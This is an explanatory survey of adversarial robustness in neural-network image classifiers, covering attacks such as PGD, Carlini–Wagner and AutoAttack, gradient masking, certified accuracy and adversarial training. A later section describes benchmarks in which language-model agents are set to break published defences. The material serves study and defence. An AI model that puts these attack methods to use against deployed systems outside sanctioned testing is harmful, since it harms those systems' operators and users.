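# Attacks, heuristics and mathematical proofs in neural network robustness: what each can establish

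## What does it mean for a network to be robust, and what are the three approaches?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Many networks are classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. A classifier is robust at an input if no small change to that input alters the label. Most trained classifiers fall surprisingly short of this. For an ordinary image classifier, one can usually compute a change that is too faint for a person to notice but switches the label from the right one to an absurd one.

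Researchers respond to this in three ways. They attack networks and observe what happens, they use heuristics that tend to make networks more stable, and they prove mathematically that a given network is stable. Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security, but safety engineers also care about the worst small disturbance, whether or not anyone causes it deliberately. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with bounded sensitivity, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) keep the word "attack" for brevity and point out that the mathematics does not require intent.

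### Scores, margins and the size of a change

To a network an image is a list of numbers. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 = 784 grey values from 0 (black) to 255 (white), which researchers usually divide by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A classifier is then a function $F$ that gives one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. If $y$ is the correct class of the input $x$, the margin is

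$$m(x) = F_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} F_j(x).$$

If a network given an image of a 3 scores "3" at 4.1 and "7" at 2.6, with every other class lower, the margin is 1.5. The answer is right as long as the margin stays positive.

A perturbation $\delta$ is a change added to the input, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit of ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ lets every pixel change independently by up to 8 grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale, so a pixel at 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128.

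Limits on the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms allow different changes to an image. Turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 in both norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 8 levels has an ℓ2 norm of 28 × 8/255, or about 0.88, but an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.031. So an ℓ2 limit of 1 allows both changes, while an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows only the second. A robustness claim is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the norm and ε.

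An adversarial example is an input that the network misclassifies and that lies within the allowed perturbation of an input it classifies correctly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts an adversarial example as meaningful only if the network classified the unperturbed image correctly. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses a looser definition, in which an adversarial example is a modified input that is similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance, and that changes the prediction to the one the attacker chose. The stricter definition covers fewer real situations, but one can prove or refute that an adversarial example in this sense exists.

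The robust radius of an input is the largest ε for which no perturbation of that size changes the answer. For a linear classifier with two classes there is a formula. Write the margin as $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with one weight $w_i$ per pixel. The most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation moves each pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The margin reaches zero at

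$$\varepsilon = \frac{m(x)}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

In ℓ2 the most damaging direction is straight against $w$, and the radius is $m(x)/\|w\|_2$.

Suppose all 784 weights are +0.05 or −0.05 and the margin is 1. The absolute weights sum to 39.2, so the ℓ∞ radius is about 0.026, or six and a half grey levels. If one shifts every pixel by that amount but chooses the signs at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical change in the margin is 28 times smaller than the change needed to reduce it to zero. The classifier is therefore robust to random noise but vulnerable to a deliberately chosen change of the same size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the accumulation of small linear effects is also the main cause of this weakness in deep networks, whereas earlier explanations had blamed nonlinearity and overfitting.

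Deep networks have no such simple formula. What one can often compute is a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ that bounds how much the output can change per unit of change in the input:

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

In the ℓ2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, which is the matrix's largest singular value. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the constant $L$ of the whole network. If $L$ is known, it can be used with the margin to calculate a radius around the input within which the network's answer cannot change.

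### How researchers found the problem

The weakness is older than deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon after.

Two groups extended the finding to neural networks in 2013. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first released in 2013) treated evasion as an optimisation problem. The attack starts from a malicious input and follows the gradient of the classifier's score downhill, staying within a fixed distance of the start. In a demonstration on MNIST, a linear classifier labelled an altered "3" as a "7" although the total change in grey levels stayed within 5,000, about 2.5% of the range available to the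 image. The more serious test used a detector that counted keywords to find malware in PDF files. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, and 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier.

Independently, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that would make an image network give a chosen wrong label. They could only approximate the minimum, but for every image they tried, they found a perturbed version that was hard to tell from the original, which they called an adversarial example. Over 64 examples for the image classifier AlexNet, the average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two grey levels.

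Two of their comparisons mattered more than the small numbers. On MNIST, an average distortion of 0.065 per pixel was enough to make a small network misclassify every training image, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors and noise of 0.3 caused 4.3%. These inputs are therefore rare, and random testing will not find them. The second comparison used two networks trained on separate halves of the data. Perturbations computed for one network and enlarged to 0.1 fooled the other on 43% of images, against 2.7% for noise of the same size, so the errors are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

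Szegedy and colleagues also tried two remedies, so their paper already contains all three approaches. They mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small MNIST network, which brought its ordinary test error below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for a standard regularisation method (dropout). This is a heuristic, and the gain they reported was in accuracy on normal images, not in measured robustness. They also bounded the Lipschitz constants of AlexNet's layers, listing eight bounds that range from 2.75 to 11 and have a product close to 800,000. They noted that small bounds guarantee that no adversarial examples can appear, though large bounds do not show that such examples exist. "Small" here has to mean small relative to the margin, and a factor of 800,000 is too large to guarantee anything useful.

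### What separates attacks, heuristics and proofs

The first approach is to attack the network with an algorithm that searches the allowed region around an input for an adversarial example. The second is to use heuristics, which are training methods, designs or scores meant to raise or estimate stability, but without proof. The third is to prove a theorem about the network at hand. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), the European edition of an international technical report on assessing the robustness of neural networks, instead divides methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. These categories concern assessment, so a training method that makes a network steadier has no obvious place among them.

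The three approaches differ in the kind of claim each can settle. "The network is robust at $x$ within ε" is a claim about every perturbation in the region, and its denial, "an adversarial example exists", is a claim about at least one. A successful attack proves the denial by producing such an input, which anyone can check by running the network once. Failed attacks, however many, don't prove robustness. Within ε = 8/255 a mid-grey pixel can take 17 values, so an image of 784 such pixels has 17^784 neighbours, a 965-digit number and far too many to test.

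The 2013 work on PDF malware already contained an example of a misleading failure, in which neural networks seemed much harder to evade than the linear classifier. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions of the score, where the gradient is close to zero and a search that follows it stops almost at once. When they added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files, it no longer stalled and evaded the same networks far more often.

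A proof has to cover all the neighbours, for instance by computing a lower bound on the margin across the whole region. If that bound is above zero, the region contains no adversarial example, so no future attack can find one there. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute such statements, and it is sound if it never declares a false property proved. A failed proof attempt is also ambiguous, because the network may be unstable at that input or the bound may just be too loose.

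Heuristics cannot establish whether a network is robust at $x$. A training method produces a new network, whose robustness at $x$ is still unknown. A score that correlates with stability may guide a designer's choices, but it does not produce an adversarial example or rule one out. Even so, most defences in use are heuristics. NIST describes many advances in mitigation as empirical and limited, adopted because they appear to work in practice, and warns that new attacks may defeat them.

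### Three accuracies

These limits can be written as an inequality between accuracies on a test set. For a fixed norm and ε, true robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and at which it is robust. Deciding this exactly for every image is in general computationally intractable, as Doldo and colleagues note, so researchers measure two stand-ins. Attacked accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly after a given attack. Certified accuracy is the share classified correctly and proved robust.

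Take an invented test set of 100 images, of which the network classifies 92 correctly. An attack finds adversarial examples for 27 of the 92, so attacked accuracy is 65%. A sound verifier proves robustness for 48, so certified accuracy is 48%. Every one of those 48 images is robust, because a sound verifier proves nothing false. Every robust image is among the 65, because where no adversarial example exists the attack cannot find one. Hence

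certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy,

and the truth lies somewhere from 48% to 65%. The 17 images in between are undecided. Suppose a stronger attack then breaks 9 of them and a tighter proof method certifies 5 more. The interval shrinks to between 53% and 56%, and the network is exactly as robust as it was before.

The inequality holds only if both sides use the same network, images, norm and ε, and it provides a simple test for mistakes. If an attack breaks a certified image, either the verifier has a bug or the attack left the allowed region. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), a paper on networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant, includes such a check using AutoAttack, a widely used group of attacks. Attacked accuracy exceeded certified accuracy at every ε. This must happen if the proofs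 are correct, but it is only weak evidence that they are, because an attack can also miss the images that a faulty proof wrongly certified.

All three figures describe the images in the test set. Extending them to new images requires an assumption about where those images come from. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) proves that certified accuracy is a lower bound on the expected accuracy against a norm-bounded adversary, provided, roughly, that inputs of different classes are a certain distance apart. It argues that without that condition, robustness and accuracy necessarily trade off. This makes sense because if a "3" and a "7" can lie within ε of each other, a classifier that never changes its answer within ε must get one of them wrong.

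### Robust, certifiable, correct

Brau and colleagues insist that being robust and being provably robust are logically independent, so failing to prove a network robust does not show that it is fragile. A network trained on heavily varied data may be very hard to fool even if there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier, by contrast, is trivial to certify because the formula above gives its exact radius at any input, but if its margins are small, the certified radii are tiny and the classifier is fragile. The 17 undecided images in the invented test set may include many for which the network is robust but cannot practically be proved so.

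A certificate also establishes only that an answer is stable, not that it is right. If the network confidently labels a "3" as an "8", a verifier may well prove that it will keep doing so throughout the region. A classifier that always answers "8" has an unlimited robust radius everywhere but is right on only about one digit in ten. Certified accuracy and true robust accuracy therefore count only correctly classified images, which excludes the eight that the network got wrong at the start. In deployment, nobody has the correct label to compare with, so a certificate shows only that the answer is stable.

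### Where the families overlap

The division into attacks, heuristics and proofs classifies kinds of argument better than it classifies techniques. Adversarial training, the best-known heuristic, runs an attack at every step. It searches for a damaging perturbation of each training image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed version. As Brau and colleagues explain, the search only approximates the worst case, so the procedure minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. A low value for that bound does not guarantee that the true worst-case loss is also low.

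Training and proof also overlap. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified methods, covers both verification and training designed to raise the certified bound. A verifier can check a finished network without changing it, whereas a Lipschitz-bounded network is made stable during training and also comes with a certificate.

Some proofs are statistical. Randomized smoothing classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and a program can only estimate that vote from a sample of copies. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) therefore gives each certificate a failure rate α, the probability that the sample produces a wrong certificate. If α is 0.001, for example, the chance that at least one of 100 certificates is wrong can be as high as about 10%. Counting certified images thus gives only an approximate certified accuracy, but the paper shows how to convert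 the count into a lower bound that holds with high probability. The left half of the inequality then also holds with high probability, rather than with certainty.

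## What does an attack establish, and what does a failed attack leave open?

An attack is an optimisation problem. Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights to make a loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large. With $L$ for the loss, the attacker looks for

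$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(F(x+\delta),\, y).$$

If this maximization could be solved exactly, with the negative of the margin as the loss, an attack would find an adversarial example whenever one existed, and a failed attack would prove robustness. An exact solution is usually infeasible for a deep network, because the loss has many local peaks and no efficient method can tell whether a given peak is the highest. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this worst-case problem with average-case performance, which can often be estimated from a few hundred or a few thousand random samples. Random sampling does not work for the worst case, so practical attacks approximate the maximum, and they differ mainly in how they search for it.

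### Searching with the gradient

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for every input value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced together with their argument about linearity, uses it once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(F(x), y)\big).$$

The method moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On a linear classifier with two classes, this is exactly the worst perturbation. On a deep network, the gradient describes the loss only near $x$, so a single long step can overshoot. Suppose the margin falls from 0.5 to −0.2 after 4 grey levels along this step, then climbs back to 0.3 after 8. With ε = 8/255, the method tests only the last point and misses the error at 4.

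Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the usual attack in 2017, takes many short steps instead:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the allowed region. In ℓ∞ this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range.
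4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network errs or the steps run out.
5. If the network never errs, start again from another random point.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one step is

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(F(x_k), y)\big).$$

With ε at 8 grey levels and α at 2, a random start might move a pixel from its original level of 120 to 125. If the loss keeps rising with brightness, the pixel moves to 127 and then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. It stays there unless a later gradient changes sign. Carlini and colleagues estimate that such attacks on ordinary photographs at ε = 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they also cite a case that needed a million.

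Carlini and Wagner (2017) turned the problem round. Instead of fixing ε and maximising the loss, their attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. In its untargeted ℓ2 form it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(m(x+\delta),\, -\kappa\big),$$

where $m$ is the margin. While the network is still right, the second term pushes the margin down. Once the margin falls below −κ that term stops changing, and only the size of the perturbation is left to reduce. A larger κ asks for a more confident error. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack finds a suitable value by binary search, since too small a $c$ leaves the label intact and too large a $c$ produces a needlessly big perturbation. The result is a distance. If the attack finds an error at ℓ2 distance 0.7, the robust radius at that input is below 0.7. One run per image also gives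 the attacked accuracy at every ε at once, because one only has to sort the images by distance, whereas PGD needs a new run for each ε.

### Searching without the gradient

Other attacks query the network and use only its outputs. The ℓ∞ version of Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues published in 2020, picks a random square patch of the image, shifts each colour channel inside it by +ε or −ε, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the search goes on. The Boundary Attack uses even less information, only the predicted label. It starts from an image the network already gets wrong and works along the decision boundary towards the original. Attacks without gradients can take many queries, and Carlini and colleagues call totals above 100,000 not abnormal.

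These gradient-free methods are useful even to an evaluator who has the weights, because they can find adversarial examples that the network's gradients don't lead to.

### AutoAttack

By 2020 the usual weakness of a robustness test was that the designers of a defence also chose the attack's settings. According to Carlini and colleagues, those settings can change success rates by orders of magnitude. Croce and Hein (2020) responded with AutoAttack, a fixed group of four attacks that leaves the user nothing to tune:

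- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves them and resumes from the best point so far.
- The same search on a different loss, aimed in turn at several specific wrong classes. This loss divides one difference of scores by another.
- FAB, a minimum-distance attack that repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a plane and steps towards it while staying close to the original image.
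- Square Attack.

An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. The digit from earlier, which scored 4.1 as a "3" and 2.6 as a "7", shows the reason for the second loss. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, first converts scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by 100 raises the margin from 1.5 to 150, so the probability of "7" falls to about 10⁻⁶⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero and PGD does not move. But the multiplication doesn't change any input's label, so every robust radius stays the same. The second loss divides one score difference by another, which cancels the factor of 100, and the search works again.

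Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a group of attacks with fixed settings, on more than 50 published models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points. Because the test is the same for everyone, it made figures from different papers comparable, and the public leaderboard RobustBench adopted it. The fixed settings are also a limitation, because AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence it is testing. Someone who adjusts a design until AutoAttack fails may have found a weakness in AutoAttack rather than a robust network.

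### What a success proves

Anyone can check a successful attack without trusting the software that produced it. They confirm that the perturbed input has valid pixel values and lies within ε of the original, then run the network on it once.

A network that uses randomness may err on an input in one run and not in the next, so *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) also applied a stricter count to two randomised defences, in which an attack succeeded only if the network erred in all ten runs. To refute a defence's claim, an attack must also stay within the limits of that claim. If the designers claimed robustness to perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, an adversarial example whose perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 may be worth knowing about, but it refutes the claim only if the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is also within 1.5.

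One adversarial example shows only that the network misclassifies that input, not how many other images are vulnerable or how often such an error would occur without an attacker.

When an attack fails, the network may be robust at that input, or the search may have stopped too early, followed a useless gradient, or contained a bug. The output looks the same in each case. Carlini and colleagues, who have broken many defences, report that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable mistake in applying them.

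### Why random noise is no substitute

It is tempting to test a network by adding noise thousands of times and counting errors. The linear classifier with 784 weights already suggested the problem, because random signs had 28 times less effect on its margin than well-chosen ones. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a general version. Let an input with $n$ values lie at distance $r$ from a flat decision boundary, and draw random points from a ball of radius $R \ge r$ around it. The probability that a point falls on the other side is at most

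$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary, so very little of the noise moves the input towards the boundary. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, noise from a ball whose radius is twice the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation crosses the boundary with a probability below 10⁻¹⁹². If the radius is ten times that length, the probability is still at most about one in ten million.

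Sutton and colleagues then measured the effect on trained networks. For three image collections they trained a separate small network for each pair of classes, and for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, they used two existing networks. They ran a gradient-based attack on the images, and for each image where it succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls several times wider than the smallest successful attack. The last three columns give the share of attackable test images on which at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations caused an error.

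| Images | Input values | Attack succeeds | Noise, 2× | Noise, 5× | Noise, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

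At twice the size of the attack, 2,000 random trials miss more than 99% of the vulnerable images. In the ImageNet rows, even noise at ten times the size rarely has an effect, which fits the dependence on dimension. The theorem matches the sizes of the numbers much less well. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 draws at ten times the size would find an error on about 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images, but the measured figure is 40.6%. Probably the boundaries curve, or the attack did not find the shortest perturbation, or both. The flat model therefore seems to explain why noise rarely finds errors, but to underestimate how often it does.

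A network can withstand nearly all random perturbations of an image and still have an adversarial one close by. Sutton, Tyukin and colleagues call this the "paradox of apparent stability" in *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* (2024). They added random noise to a picture of a cat, changing each pixel by up to 1.6 on a scale where 1 is the whole range from black to white. Only 83 of 2,000 such perturbations changed the label.

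Random testing is a sound way to measure how often a network errs under a known kind of noise, such as sensor noise, but it is poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients if it leaves the attacker without a useful gradient to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, but following the gradient no longer finds them. The flat score regions that protected neural networks in the 2013 malware experiments had this effect, and so does multiplying the scores by 100.

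Athalye and colleagues examined how common this was in nine defence papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, but none offered a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of those seven defences completely and one partly, under the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

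They found three mechanisms and a countermeasure for each. Some defences contain an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards. For example, if a filter returns nearly the same image, the attacker can ignore the filter when computing the gradient. Other defences transform the input at random, which makes the gradient from one run misleading for the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. A third group passes the image through a long loop of computation, in which gradients become vanishingly small or extremely large. The attacker can then rewrite the problem in other variables or again substitute an approximation.

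Four of the defences show how far the figures fell:

| Defence | How it masks the gradient | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a string of 0s and 1s | Steps with no usable derivative | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from clean patches | No usable derivative, and random | over 60% | 0% |
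| Random resizing and padding | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more typical ones | Long computation | 46% | 9% |

The paper that proposed random resizing as a defense had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. The attack on Defense-GAN succeeded only partly. This defense replaces the input with a similar image from a generative model, and it kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

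Thermometer encoding also shows that masking can hide the harm a defense does. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to reach 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, while adversarial training alone held at about 50%. Adding thermometer encoding had therefore made the network less robust, even though it raised the measured robustness in the original evaluation. The original results contained a sign of this, because adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than the attack with full access had managed.

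The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training. Under attack, one kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and the other kept 15% at ε = 0.015. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either defence's accuracy below what its designers had claimed.

### The rules that followed

The main lesson was that an evaluation needs adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues built their 2019 guidelines around this. The attacker may know everything except the random numbers drawn at run time, and the evaluator has to ask why existing attacks fail and change them to address the reason.

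Much of the rest of their checklist consists of tests of the attack itself:

- Double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, it had not converged.
- Raise ε until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into solid grey, so a network that still seems accurate there is evidence of a broken attack.
- Compare attacks that should differ in strength. Many steps should beat one, and full access should beat queries alone. The reverse order suggests masking.
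- Switch off the defence, or fix its randomness, and confirm that the attack now works.
- Combine attacks image by image. If one attack breaks 30 of 92 correctly classified images, another breaks 25, and together they break 40, then 52 images have survived, not 62.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a useless defence could pass all of it. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to a similar misuse of five warning signs from the 2018 study, whose absence researchers had begun to treat as proof that a defence did not mask gradients. The signs do not cover every case, so their absence is not proof, particularly for defences that inject random noise.

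In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen more published defences with methods fitted to each, and broke all of them. *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that these defences had already gone through adaptive evaluation. This makes the result more worrying than the 2018 one, because the earlier designers had mostly used standard attacks that did not suit their defences, whereas these designers had tried to attack their own work but had not done it well enough. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis.

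### How reliable are attack evaluations now?

Language models have since made that conclusion testable. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An AI agent receives the code and 1,000 images and has to produce adversarial examples. It succeeds against a defence if it cuts accuracy to less than half that on unperturbed images.

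In the first version, of March 2025, the best agent on real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. The benchmark splits the work into four stages, which show where each of the other 40 attempts failed. In 20 cases the agent never got the defended network running in the required form. In nine more it could not obtain a gradient, in another nine the gradient was no use for even a single step, and in two the many-step attack failed. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, largely because they kept calling functions that did not exist in it. These failures show the agent's limits and provide very little evidence about the networks. Someone who used the agent as a test would have passed 40 defences, including 29 on which no attack had run.

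The figures had risen quickly by the July 2025 conference version, in which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well as Opus 4 on the exercises, at 75%, but broke only 13% of the real defences, so success on tidy code is a poor guide to success on research code. These results are from mid-2025, and newer models may well do better. The models could also have seen published breaks of some of the defences in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results in the March tests.

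Human evaluators still have many defences to re-test and little incentive to do so. In 2019 there was about one re-evaluation paper for every ten papers proposing a defence. By 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, and Carlini, Rando and colleagues observe that researchers no longer consider breaking a single defence worth publishing. An ordinary network's accuracy under AutoAttack, measured with working gradients, therefore deserves more trust than a higher figure for an unusual defence that only its designers have attacked. The same problem has reappeared with defences for language-model agents, where *AutoDojo* finds that fixed tests often overstate the protection.

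Cheap agents could help with this, since an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in the March tests. Old software is a harder obstacle. Carlini, Rando and colleagues began with 211 papers that proposed distinct defences and had public code, but could reproduce only 46 after a few hours of manual effort on each. Most of the others failed for mundane reasons such as outdated libraries and missing instructions. Until that code runs, nobody can check those papers' robustness figures by attacking the original networks.

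## Which heuristics make a network more stable, and at what cost?

Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences in 2018, and the only two whose claims held were forms of adversarial training. Adversarial training is still the standard way to make a network more stable under small, bounded perturbations. Most other heuristics either refine it or try to avoid its extra computation.

### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

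Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the engineer's. Madry and colleagues made this form standard in 2017. One training step, with typical settings for small photographs, goes as follows:

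1. Draw 128 images and their labels.
2. For each image, run ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current weights to find a damaging perturbation.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the gradient of the loss on the perturbed images with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient and throw the perturbations away, because the weights they were meant to fool have changed.

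Every attack step needs a pass forwards and backwards through the network, so ten of them make training about eleven times as expensive.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst perturbation lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so training minimises the loss at the reduced margin. The earlier classifier has 784 weights of ±0.05 and a margin of 1. At ε = 0.02, its worst-case margin is 0.216, and the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ rises from 0.31 to 0.59. Each unit of weight lowers the worst-case margin by ε, so weight on a pixel that contributes less than ε per unit lowers that margin overall. Training shrinks such weights and so discards weak evidence that would have helped on unperturbed images, which is one reason why robustness can reduce accuracy.

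### Why it gives no guarantee

In a deep network, the ten-step search may miss the worst point, so training reduces only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. That bound can fall because the network has become more robust or because the worst point has become harder to find, and the training procedure does not distinguish between the two cases.

Single-step training replaces PGD with one step of the fast gradient sign method, so it takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary training. In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that a random starting point makes it competitive with many-step training. They also described a failure they called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under a many-step attack can fall to nearly zero within about one pass through the data, while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high or even improves.

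Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) traced the collapse to the shape of the loss, which bends so sharply inside the allowed region that the gradient at the starting point no longer indicates where the loss is high. The earlier example of a margin that turns negative after 4 grey levels and recovers by 8 has this shape. Engineers can catch the collapse by running a many-step attack on some images during training and stopping when accuracy under that attack diverges from accuracy under the single-step attack. Networks trained this way can be moderately robust. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a report on an automated testing framework, lists the single-step network of Wong and colleagues at 43.2% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

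### TRADES

A network can fail under attack in two ways. It may misclassify the image from the start, or it may classify the image correctly but have a decision boundary within ε. TRADES, a training method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, has a separate term for each source of error:

$$L(F(x),y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

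Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The second term does not use the correct label and penalises any change in the output.

Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. The first term is then 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 6, a common choice, the second term contributes 1.36, so training mainly pushes the two outputs to agree. The network can achieve this partly by becoming less confident on the original image. Raising β therefore tends to increase robustness but reduce accuracy on unperturbed images.

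TRADES also only searches for the inner maximum, so it can hide errors in the same way as other adversarial training. Talluri cites work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which some combinations of batch size, β and learning rate masked gradients and inflated robustness figures.

### More training images

Many-step adversarial training rarely collapses, but it does overfit. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. More data delays this, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

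Researchers can generate more training images by training a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into pictures step by step, on the same 50,000 images and having it produce millions of new ones. They label each new image with either the class they requested from the generator or the class predicted by an ordinary classifier. The network then trains on fewer repeated images and has less opportunity to memorise them. Zekai Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack this way.

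Generated images can be ambiguous or carry the wrong label, and a generator cannot reliably supply variety that its training set lacked. The method also takes a lot of computation. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that used 300 million distinct images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations for a classifier with ten classes.

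### Penalties on gradients and weights

Penalties try to get some of the same effect without running an attack. Near an image the loss is almost linear, and the worst perturbation of a linear function has a formula. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, derive it for any p-norm. For ℓ∞ the approximation is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1,$$

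where the last factor is the sum of the absolute slopes over all input values. An engineer can add that sum to the training loss, which makes the network less sensitive around the training images.

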